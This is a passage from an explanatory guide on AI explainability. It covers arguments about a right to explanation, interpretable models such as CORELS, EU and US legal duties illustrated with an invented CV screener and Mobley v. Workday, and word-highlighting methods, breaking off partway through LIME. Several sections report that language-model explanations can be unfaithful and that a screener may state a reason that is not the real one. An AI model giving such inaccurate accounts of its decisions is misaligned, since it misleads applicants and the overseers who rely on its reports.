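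One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, though he was qualified. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have done so, because they don't have a lawyer for a father. The score gives an applicant some evidence, but most people can't tell whether it was sensible to use the score unless the employer explains why it did.

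Under the proposed right, institutions would have to describe their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and provide experts free of charge to help people use that information. They would not have to reconstruct how a program reached each result. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year, which led it to send false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

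The applicant in the invented example could use a general rule in the same way. If the employer says that it rejects people with no payroll work in the past year, she can point out freelance work that the screener missed, or argue that a year is too strict. But the rule must accurately describe how the screener decides. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, yet treats explanations of complex programs as possible and easy to produce, partly because developers can build a simpler program that imitates the complex one. This is optimistic, because a simple imitation can match most outputs and still give the wrong reason for this applicant's rejection.

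Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation but does not claim that employers must explain all or even most hiring decisions. The right doesn't apply when little is at stake. When a decision distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to satisfy the rules. Decisions that distribute benefits allow more abstract explanations, and Vredenburgh considers one employer's rejection less serious than a refusal of credit. That is reasonable for a single employer, but less so if many employers buy the same screener, because an applicant could then face the same rule at each of them.

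Other philosophers reject a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming paper, argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) think that an interest in self-advocacy can't support such a right by itself. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. In such cases, demanding full explanations would make decisions worse, whether people or machines made them. They still accept that organisations sometimes owe full explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

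This objection is strongest for jobs where nobody can say in advance what a good candidate looks like, such as the head of a new research group. It is much weaker for the invented payroll job, because the advert already lists what the employer wants. If the screener uses other criteria, the applicant has a good reason to ask why.

### What different users need and choose

Calderon and Reichart describe four perspectives on the need for interpretability. Developers want to find out why a model fails so that they can fix it. Businesses want sound decisions, legal compliance and customers who trust them. Scientists use models to learn about people. In one study, researchers examined what a model had learned from Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. From the social perspective, people want to know whether a system is fair and safe enough to accept.

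An analysis of published research suggests that different needs lead to different choices of interpretability method. About two-thirds of healthcare papers used methods that explain single decisions, which is what a patient or therapist usually wants. In neuroscience, three-quarters of papers used methods that describe a model's general patterns. Studies of how a model's internal parts work together were about five times as common in language research as outside it.

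Outside language research, explanations in ordinary language became much more common when large language models arrived. Among papers from 2023 and 2024, 48.7% of those that used such models relied on these explanations, compared with 6.2% of those that did not. Calderon and Reichart attribute this partly to convenience, because a user only has to ask the model for a reason. They also note that researchers consider these explanations unfaithful. The figures therefore show what researchers find easy to use, which may not be what they need, and do not cover recruiters or patients.

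People may also avoid explanations that they ought to want. In *Preference for Explanations*, Chan (2025) asked participants to act as loan officers and use an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. According to a summary from Harvard, participants avoided explanations that might force them to confront discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. Their avoidance varied with their financial incentives, but this difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced demographic information.

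A second experiment removed the fairness question and used a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap. Chan concluded that people ask for too few explanations because they don't foresee how useful an explanation will be when combined with what they already know. A recruiter who knows why an applicant took a career break is in a similar position. So an employer shouldn't drop explanations just because its recruiters never open them, particularly if the recruiters' targets reward speed.

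### The case for judging systems by their results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and scientists are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood, but patients benefited from both drugs. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat AI the same way. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can understand it, they will miss some diseases and order some unnecessary tests. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long performed drastic operations for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent the disease from returning, until trials proved the theory wrong.

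In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) replies to London and others partly by granting, for argument's sake, that only results matter. An accurate system still doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide what to do with its output. In one experiment he describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, so they had apparently stopped paying attention. The evidence on whether explanations correct this problem is mixed so far.

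A drug trial measures what happens to patients, which a benchmark score does not. A vendor who cites aspirin in defence of an unexplained triage tool should therefore have a trial in which patients did better with the tool than without it. With such a trial, the case for using the tool is strong, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice" and argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If they refuse to use the more accurate system, its accuracy won't help their patients. But their preference could be mistaken, and Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to accommodate an institution's bias against new methods.

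Durán and Jongsma made a more general argument in 2021, which Buijsman also sets out. They hold that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can explain the process. A doctor could trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by a system on that basis. Reliability includes how developers built and maintained the system and whether experts consider its inputs relevant, as well as how well it scores on tests. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

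This is a good reason to believe a system's results in general, but it is less helpful to someone who has received a wrong one. The invented screener disagrees with recruiters on 8% of test CVs. An applicant who suspects she is one of its mistakes gains nothing from hearing that it is usually right. She may accept all the facts the employer recorded about her and object only to its conclusion. Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation in that situation.

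Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people can achieve the aims behind interpretability by other means. According to Buijsman, she considers three aims. The first is justification, which reliability can supply. The second is preventing discrimination, which people can detect by comparing results across groups and reduce with methods that don't require an explanation. The third is helping decision-makers combine the system's judgement with their own, and she thinks they only need to know which features the system considered to do this. Buijsman thinks this last proposal is unlikely to work, because showing people which features mattered has generally not improved their decisions.

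Her point about discrimination is stronger. An employer that wants to know whether the screener rejects more women than men should count the rejections. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, agree that such counts are vital, but point out that they work only for characteristics the employer has thought of and recorded. Many employers can't easily collect data on race or disability. Some unfair rules have nothing to do with a protected group. A hospital accepted only candidates with computer programming experience when it needed people to enter patient data. Applicants for a clerk's job were rejected if they didn't mention floor-buffing.

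Nobody would have thought to test for floor-buffing. But people found these rules by investigating how the employers hired, and the examples don't show that an automatic explanation would have revealed them. They support looking at individual rejections more than they support any particular method of explaining them. Once someone has found a suspicious rule, Krishnan's kind of statistical test is the right way to measure the damage.

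### Whether people explain themselves any better

People often explain their own decisions poorly, so it may seem unfair to demand better explanations from a machine. Lipton notes that employers and universities have credited candidates with "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination. A recruiter may also sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision.

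Buijsman replies that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to judge. A manager can hear a recruiter's reason, find it weak and overrule the decision. This is true, but a language system can also produce a sentence for the manager to judge, so Buijsman's point doesn't establish a difference between the recruiter and the system.

A better reason for expecting more of machines is that they are easier to test. An employer can repeatedly give the hypothetical screener the same CV with and without the career break, whereas a recruiter would remember the first version when reading the second. One system may also handle every application, so a bad rule would affect everyone, while different recruiters may make different mistakes. The weakness of human explanations is therefore a reason to test explanations from both people and machines.

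### Models that people can understand by design

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can understand instead of adding explanations to models they can't. An added explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether the current case is in the other 10%.

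Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A program called CORELS produced an alternative with three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

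CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes the following total as small as possible:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the best list is difficult because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

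Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 130 items, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a form with three items, it is about 3%.

Rudin denies that interpretability necessarily makes a model less accurate. She argues this most firmly for structured data, such as ages and numbers of offences, where each item already means something. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped her team correct the data, which improved predictions more than changing the method did. Buijsman cites four later studies that also found no clear trade-off.

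The three rules matched COMPAS, a secret questionnaire, which is weak evidence that they could match a large neural network. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Her more general claim, that developers often haven't tried to build a simple model, is easier to accept.

### How far this carries over to text

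Text has no ready-made items like age. A model can treat each word as an item, but it then has thousands of them, and the meaning of one often depends on another, as with "not". Lipton argues that even a simple formula becomes hard to understand when it has too many parts or when its inputs are elaborate combinations that developers constructed. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, lists ten major challenges for interpretable models, none specifically about text.

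Some language systems are only partly interpretable. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe models that break a question into named steps, such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". A person can read the steps, but a neural network carries out each one and may not do what the step's name suggests. They report few successes for language models that are interpretable by design, and say that basic interpretable models such as decision trees can't compete with pretrained language models. Most companies also lack the expertise to build something better.

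A more promising compromise is the concept bottleneck model, which Calderon and Reichart describe. A neural network extracts features that people understand, and a simple model then makes the decision from those features alone. Chekin and colleagues' CV matcher applies a similar idea to recruitment, which shows that a system in commercial use can return separate, named judgements. It is unclear from the matcher's results whether splitting the judgement improves or worsens the choice of candidates.

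The employer in the invented example could ask for a screener of this type. One part would record facts from the CV, such as five years of payroll work, a last job that ended in 2024 and no certificate. A short points system, based on the advert, would then use those facts to decide between "invite" and "reject". Nobody could fully explain how the first part reads a CV, but the applicant could check the facts it recorded and prove an error, such as two years of payroll work instead of five.

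Suppose this version agreed with recruiters on 900 of the 1,000 test CVs, compared with 920 for the original. Some of the recruiters' past decisions were probably bad, so the drop of two percentage points might not be a loss. The employer would learn more by testing both versions on pairs of CVs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified, as Castleman and colleagues did.

The compromise isn't available for tasks like translating a contract or writing a good summary, because the output is too varied for a short list of rules to produce. Rudin's position therefore applies to high-stakes text systems that classify or score people on a few criteria, but not to language systems in general. She also suggests that companies selling a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This proposal is still useful, because a buyer can ask for that comparison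 today, and a vendor who has never made it can't claim that the complexity is necessary.

### Giving the system a different job

An organisation can sometimes avoid having to explain a model by changing what the model does. Buijsman argues that people need an explanation of the final decision, which a person can provide if the system's output doesn't determine that decision. In one project, a system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggested possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient had sepsis. Doctors could then use the test results to explain their diagnosis.

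In another arrangement, a health insurer's system paid claims that scored high enough and passed the rest to employees, who assessed them without its help. A person could therefore explain every rejection to the claimant.

The hypothetical employer could copy this by inviting the highest-scoring applicants automatically and having recruiters read all the other CVs without seeing the scores. But interview places are limited, whereas paying one insurance claim doesn't normally prevent the insurer from paying another. If the screener unfairly favours members of a trade association and fills eight of ten places with them, the result will be unfair even if recruiters give honest reasons for rejecting other applicants. The employer would have to reserve enough places for the applicants recruiters assess, and keep testing the automatic invitations.

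### Five questions to ask before demanding an explanation

The answers below are for four hypothetical tools. Their order matters, because a reliable check on the output can make the other questions unnecessary.

| Question | Spam filter | Translation tool | Invented screener | Clinical triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the output before it does harm? | Usually, by looking in the spam folder | Only someone who reads both languages | Not without reading the CV again | Partly, if a clinician examines the patient |
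| Does the score measure the real aim? | Mostly | Partly, since one wrong word can matter more than ten others | No, it measures agreement with recruiters | Not if it reflects how doctors treated past patients |
| Will conditions change? | Constantly, as spammers adapt | Yes, with new subjects | Yes, with new jobs and applicants | Yes, and the tool itself changes who gets treatment |
| Can someone contest the result? | Yes, by moving the message back | Only if they notice the mistake | Only if they know the reason | The clinician can, but the patient may be too ill |
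| Who needs to know what? | Developers need to know about repeated mistakes | Readers need to know which passages are doubtful | Applicants need a reason, and the employer needs the general pattern | Clinicians need a quick reason, and the hospital needs the general pattern |

A spam filter's users don't need explanations of its decisions if it is tested regularly and they can easily recover messages. Explanations become necessary if the filter deletes messages without notice, or if it blocks a small company's invoices and the company can't find out why. But spammers would use a detailed public explanation to avoid the filter.

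A translation tool mostly needs better checks on its output. A mistranslated menu does a tourist little harm. With a medical consent form, a patient couldn't tell from a description of the model's reasoning whether the translation was right, so the hospital should pay a qualified translator to check it. Developers may still want explanations to find out why the tool keeps making a certain mistake.

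The screener needs explanations because its wrong rejections go unnoticed, its score measures the wrong thing, and the people it rejects can't respond without a reason. The applicant needs to know what counted against her, specifically enough to dispute it. The employer needs to know what the screener does across all applications, including whether it penalises career breaks. The employer should first ask whether a version with named criteria and a short points system would work nearly as well. Legal duties may add further requirements.

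The hospital should begin by testing the triage tool in a trial that measures patient outcomes. It also needs to know the tool's general patterns before the trial starts, because a mistake like the one about asthma could kill someone during it. Clinicians at the bedside have little time, so they need a short reason that they can compare with the patient's condition. If patients do better with the tool than without it, and no interpretable model performs as well, the hospital should use it even if those reasons are incomplete. Clinicians should then record their own assessment before they see the tool's, so that they still have a chance of noticing a patient it wrongly ranks as low risk.

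## Finding out what the law requires

An employer that sees no need for explanations may still be legally required to give them. The rules in the European Union and the United States differ in who has to explain a decision, who can ask, how soon the answer is due and what it must contain. They also differ in whether the explanation must be faithful. Some require the reasons that actually produced the result, while an organisation could probably comply with others by describing the system's role.

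### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must normally answer within one month.

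Lawyers long disagreed about how much explanation this phrase requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answered much of the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because her credit standing was insufficient. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so knowing the score would not have told her why the operator had refused.

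An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving a woman meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision about her, or even an adequate reason for being unable to. The court that had to enforce this ruling wasn't sure what the company now had to provide, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The CJEU held that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), and handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard.

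The court suggested that it may be appropriate to explain a result by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed it. Researchers call the changed input a counterfactual. For the invented payroll applicant, the employer could delete the line "2024–2026: career break", run the CV again, and report that the output changed from "reject" to "invite".

A company can't refuse to explain merely by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

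The words "actually applied" are the closest EU law comes to requiring faithfulness. A leaflet on how credit scoring usually works would not meet this standard, nor would a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the result. However, the judgment doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match a model that nobody fully understands, or how a controller should show that it does. A regulator can check a counterfactual by running the system again, but a counterfactual is incomplete because other changes to the same CV might also have reversed the result.

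### When a recruiter is involved

Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the hypothetical screener only makes recommendations. An employer might therefore think putting a recruiter between the recommendation and the rejection removes the duty.

Whether the rule covers the screener depends on what the recruiter does. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the CJEU held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still apply if the recruiter clicks "accept" on nearly every recommendation, but it probably doesn't if the recruiter reads the CV and often disagrees. In that case the applicant can still ask for her personal data, which would normally include the recommendation, but Article 15(1)(h) doesn't entitle her to the logic behind it.

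This makes the employer's records important. If recruiters followed 990 of the screener's last 1,000 recommendations and spent ten seconds on each, the employer would struggle to show that a person had made the decisions.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and the invented screener does both. A provider can sometimes avoid the classification by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as the screener does when it rates them from their CVs.

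Article 13 covers what a provider, the company that develops a system, owes a deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" makes it unclear whether a provider whose system can't explain individual outputs has to add that ability. Article 13 gives applicants nothing directly, but an employer that gets poor information from its provider will find it hard to explain anything to them.

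Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for providing them.

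This right is broader than the GDPR's in that it applies even when a recruiter makes the final decision, but it requires less of the explanation's content. Suppose the employer replies that the screener recommended rejection, that a recruiter followed the recommendation, and that the main reason was a lack of recent payroll experience. The employer's records can confirm the first two statements. The third may only repeat the reason the screener wrote for its own recommendation, which might not be the real one.

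A court could well require faithful explanations under Article 86 too, since a false reason is hardly "meaningful". But the article has no equivalent of "actually applied", and an employer could argue that it has to explain its own decision, not the model's calculations. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the right, so the GDPR takes precedence when a decision is fully automated.

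### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the application of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The delay includes Article 13, which is in Section 2.

The amending regulation doesn't reword Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or give it a new date, so on the wording the article still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) gives the same date in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), but wrote the manual before the amendment. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), warns companies not to assume a blanket postponement and advises them to check the date of each obligation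 separately.

There are two reasons to doubt that the right already applies. The first is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk is in Section 1, which has been postponed. An employer could argue that no screener is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III is not part of Chapter III, and that Article 86 refers to the annex directly.

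The amended Article 111(2) may be a bigger obstacle for applicants. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to "operators" only if the design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, and every screener in use in December 2026 was on the market before December 2027. Read literally, the clause exempts employers using those screeners from Article 86 for now, and for as long as the design does not change significantly. But the regulation's explanation of the clause is mostly about giving providers time and sparing them new certification, which suggests that its drafters were not thinking about applicants' rights.

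The official text does not resolve the conflict, so it is unsettled whether Article 86 binds employers today. An employer that refuses a request on this ground takes a legal risk to save a little work, and it may still have to provide much the same information under the GDPR.

The postponement also delays until December 2027 another provision of Chapter III, which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. The applicant in the invented example might therefore already have a right to an explanation of a system that the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell her about.

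The exemption for older systems also covers later sales of the same design. If the vendor first sells the screener in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version in 2029 without meeting Article 13. Employers that want the documentation should require it in the contract.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The United States has no general federal law that entitles job applicants to an explanation. Credit applicants have had such a law since the 1970s, and it is stricter than the AI Act about whether explanations are faithful.

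The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, apply when a lender refuses credit or takes another adverse action. The lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give its reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

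Suppose a lender's model refuses someone because of a two-year gap in employment, and the applicant has worked for the same employer for the five years since. The lender would have to give the gap as the reason. Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons, including length of employment, but ticking that box would be wrong, even though it would be quick and sound reasonable.

Regulation B's official commentary also says that lenders must give the actual reason for a decision, even if it sounds implausible. If the age of an applicant's car lowered their score, the lender must say so, whether or not the applicant can see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

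But the commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or how much it mattered. The CJEU requires more under the GDPR, where people must be able to understand how the system used their data. A lender still has to work out which of a model's many inputs were the principal ones, and different ranking methods can give different answers.

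### Which federal guidance still stands

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, once published guidance on applying it to AI. A 2022 circular dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the sample form's checklist when the reasons listed there don't accurately or specifically identify the lender's actual reasons.

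The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, reports that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents because of its general policy against issuing guidance and didn't question their content. The CFPB also planned to review whether to reinstate some of them. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a list by the law firm Morgan Lewis, had no circular on complex algorithms among the guidance still in force on 2 April 2026.

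However, a trade-press column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, which says that lenders using machine learning remain responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. The report is unconfirmed. The circular's number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two, or the CFPB may have reissued the old guidance under a new number. A lender should find the new circular on the CFPB's own site before citing it.

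The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the rule itself, so it remains even if the agency withdraws a circular explaining how it reads the rule.

None of this requires the employer in the example to explain a rejection, because a job is not credit. The 2024 circular was more relevant because it covered scores that employers get from outside companies. Such a score may still fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights over reports that others compile about them, but employers no longer have the agency's guidance on when the Act applies.

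### Colorado's 30-day notice

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

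The law applies when an organisation uses automated technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job. A recruiter's involvement therefore doesn't remove the duty, although it can under the GDPR. When people deal with the organisation, it must tell them clearly that it uses such technology. If the result is adverse, it must give them a further notice within 30 days, even if they don't ask for one.

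Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* lists what that notice must contain:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it
- instructions and a simple process for requesting more information about the technology and the data it used
- an explanation of the person's right to correct inaccurate data and to request meaningful human review and reconsideration.

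The list doesn't include the reasons for the decision, whereas the 2024 law would have required organisations to disclose the principal reasons. Under the new law, the employer might write that "an automated system compared your CV with the advert and recommended that we reject it, and a recruiter agreed". That accurately describes the decision and the system's role, but the applicant doesn't know that her career break caused the rejection.

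The state's attorney general must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and those rules may add more detail. Until then, human review is probably the law's most useful feature for applicants. A recruiter who reads the CV properly could notice that five years of payroll experience meets the requirement, whatever the screener's reason was. The right to correct data helps this applicant less because nothing on her CV is wrong.

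Applicants can't sue under these provisions. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that only the attorney general can enforce them. Unless a violation is known or repeated, the attorney general must first give the organisation 60 days to fix it.

### Suing without knowing the score

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows what happens when applicants have no right to an explanation. Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. One of its tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match, much as the invented screener does.

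Derek Mobley is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. When he sued in 2023, he couldn't say which employers had used which tools, or how any of the tools had rated him. He had to infer from the speed and number of the rejections that software was responsible.

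Workday argued that it was not the employer and didn't make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. That left disparate impact, the claim that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

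In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other people too. The group consists of people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied an employment recommendation. Workday objected that their circumstances varied too much, but she decided that they all shared the question of whether its system had a disparate impact on older applicants.

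The federal age discrimination law requires each person to opt in to this kind of case. An applicant can hardly know whether to do so, because only Workday and its customers can find out whose applications the tools assessed. In July 2025, more than two years after Mobley sued, the parties were still establishing who had been scored. That month the judge ruled that the group included people assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched those features on.

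None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. Anyone relying on the case should check the court's docket for later decisions.

Mobley would have learned from a notice like Colorado's, within 30 days of each rejection, whether an automated system had played a material part. He might have learned from an explanation under the GDPR what counted against him. Neither would have proved disparate impact, because that requires comparing results across age groups. Every explanation could truthfully cite "no recent experience" while the system rejected older applicants far more often than younger ones.

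### What the screener's operator would owe

Suppose the invented employer hires in Austria and Colorado, and testing has confirmed that the career break caused the payroll applicant's rejection. A good answer to an Austrian request could be short: "The system used the job titles, skills and dates on your CV. It rejected your application mainly because of the break from 2024 to 2026. It would have recommended an interview for the same CV without the line about the break."

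Before writing this letter, the employer has to test the screener's stated reason about payroll software instead of copying it. It will then have to defend a rule that penalises career breaks, and some employers may find that uncomfortable enough to change the rule.

| Duty | Who owes it, and when | Must the reasons be the real ones? | What the applicant in the invented example would get |
|---|---|---|---|
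| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, normally within a month of a request | Yes, the controller must describe the procedure "actually applied" | If no recruiter really decides, an account of which CV details the screener used and how, perhaps with a counterfactual |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the deployer, from 2 December 2027 | It must enable the deployer to interpret the output | Nothing directly, but the vendor owes the employer usable instructions |
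| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, on request, with no stated deadline and an unsettled starting date | Not expressly | The screener's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a recruiter made it |
| Regulation B | A lender, generally within 30 days of a complete application | Yes, they must be factors "actually considered or scored" | Nothing, because a job is not credit, though a lender with a similar model would have to name the career break |
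| Colorado SB 26-189 | The deployer, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, from 1 January 2027 unless delayed | Not expressly, and the attorney general's rules may add detail | A description of the decision and the screener's role, a way to request more information, and notice of her rights to correct data and obtain human review |

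## Producing and testing highlighted words

An employer that tells an applicant she was rejected because of her career break needs a reliable way to establish that. Highlights are a common starting point, but different methods can mark different words in the same text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four standard methods to explain one classification of a film review. One method ranked the name "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it last, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to actors' names could not confirm or rule that out from these rankings.

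### Deleting words and measuring gradients

The simplest method, occlusion, removes or replaces one word at a time and records how the output changes. Suppose a model gives the text "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive. Without "not" the probability is 0.9, and without "good" it is 0.4. Including "not" therefore lowers the probability by 0.8, and including "good" lowers it by 0.3.

Occlusion works on any system that returns a probability, so a buyer can use it without seeing inside the model. It needs one run of the model for each word, plus one for the full text. Its main weakness is that it can miss repeated information. If a CV mentions a career break twice, deleting either mention alone may not change the probability, in which case neither would get a high score.

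Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. The method is fast because software can calculate the gradient for every token at once. But the result for each token is another long list of numbers, which a developer has to reduce to a single score.

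Suppose one token has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −4). A developer could score the token by the length of the gradient, √(3² + 4²) = 5, or by the average of its numbers, −0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adding the results gives a third score, 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. All three methods are in use. The length is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not the direction of the effect.

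Gradients can also be close to zero when a model is already almost certain, even if removing a word would change its mind. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, deals with this by starting from a blank text and moving towards the real one in small steps:

score of a token = (its embedding − the blank embedding) · average gradient along the way

The dot means the same multiplying and adding as before. The developer has to decide what counts as blank, such as a row of zeros or a special token that stands for a hidden or unknown word.

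### LIME's stand-in model

LIME, the method with which Ribeiro and colleagues examined the newsgroup classifier, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single input. It works in five steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its probability.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
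4. Fit a formula that starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each word that is present.
5. Use those amounts as the words' scores.

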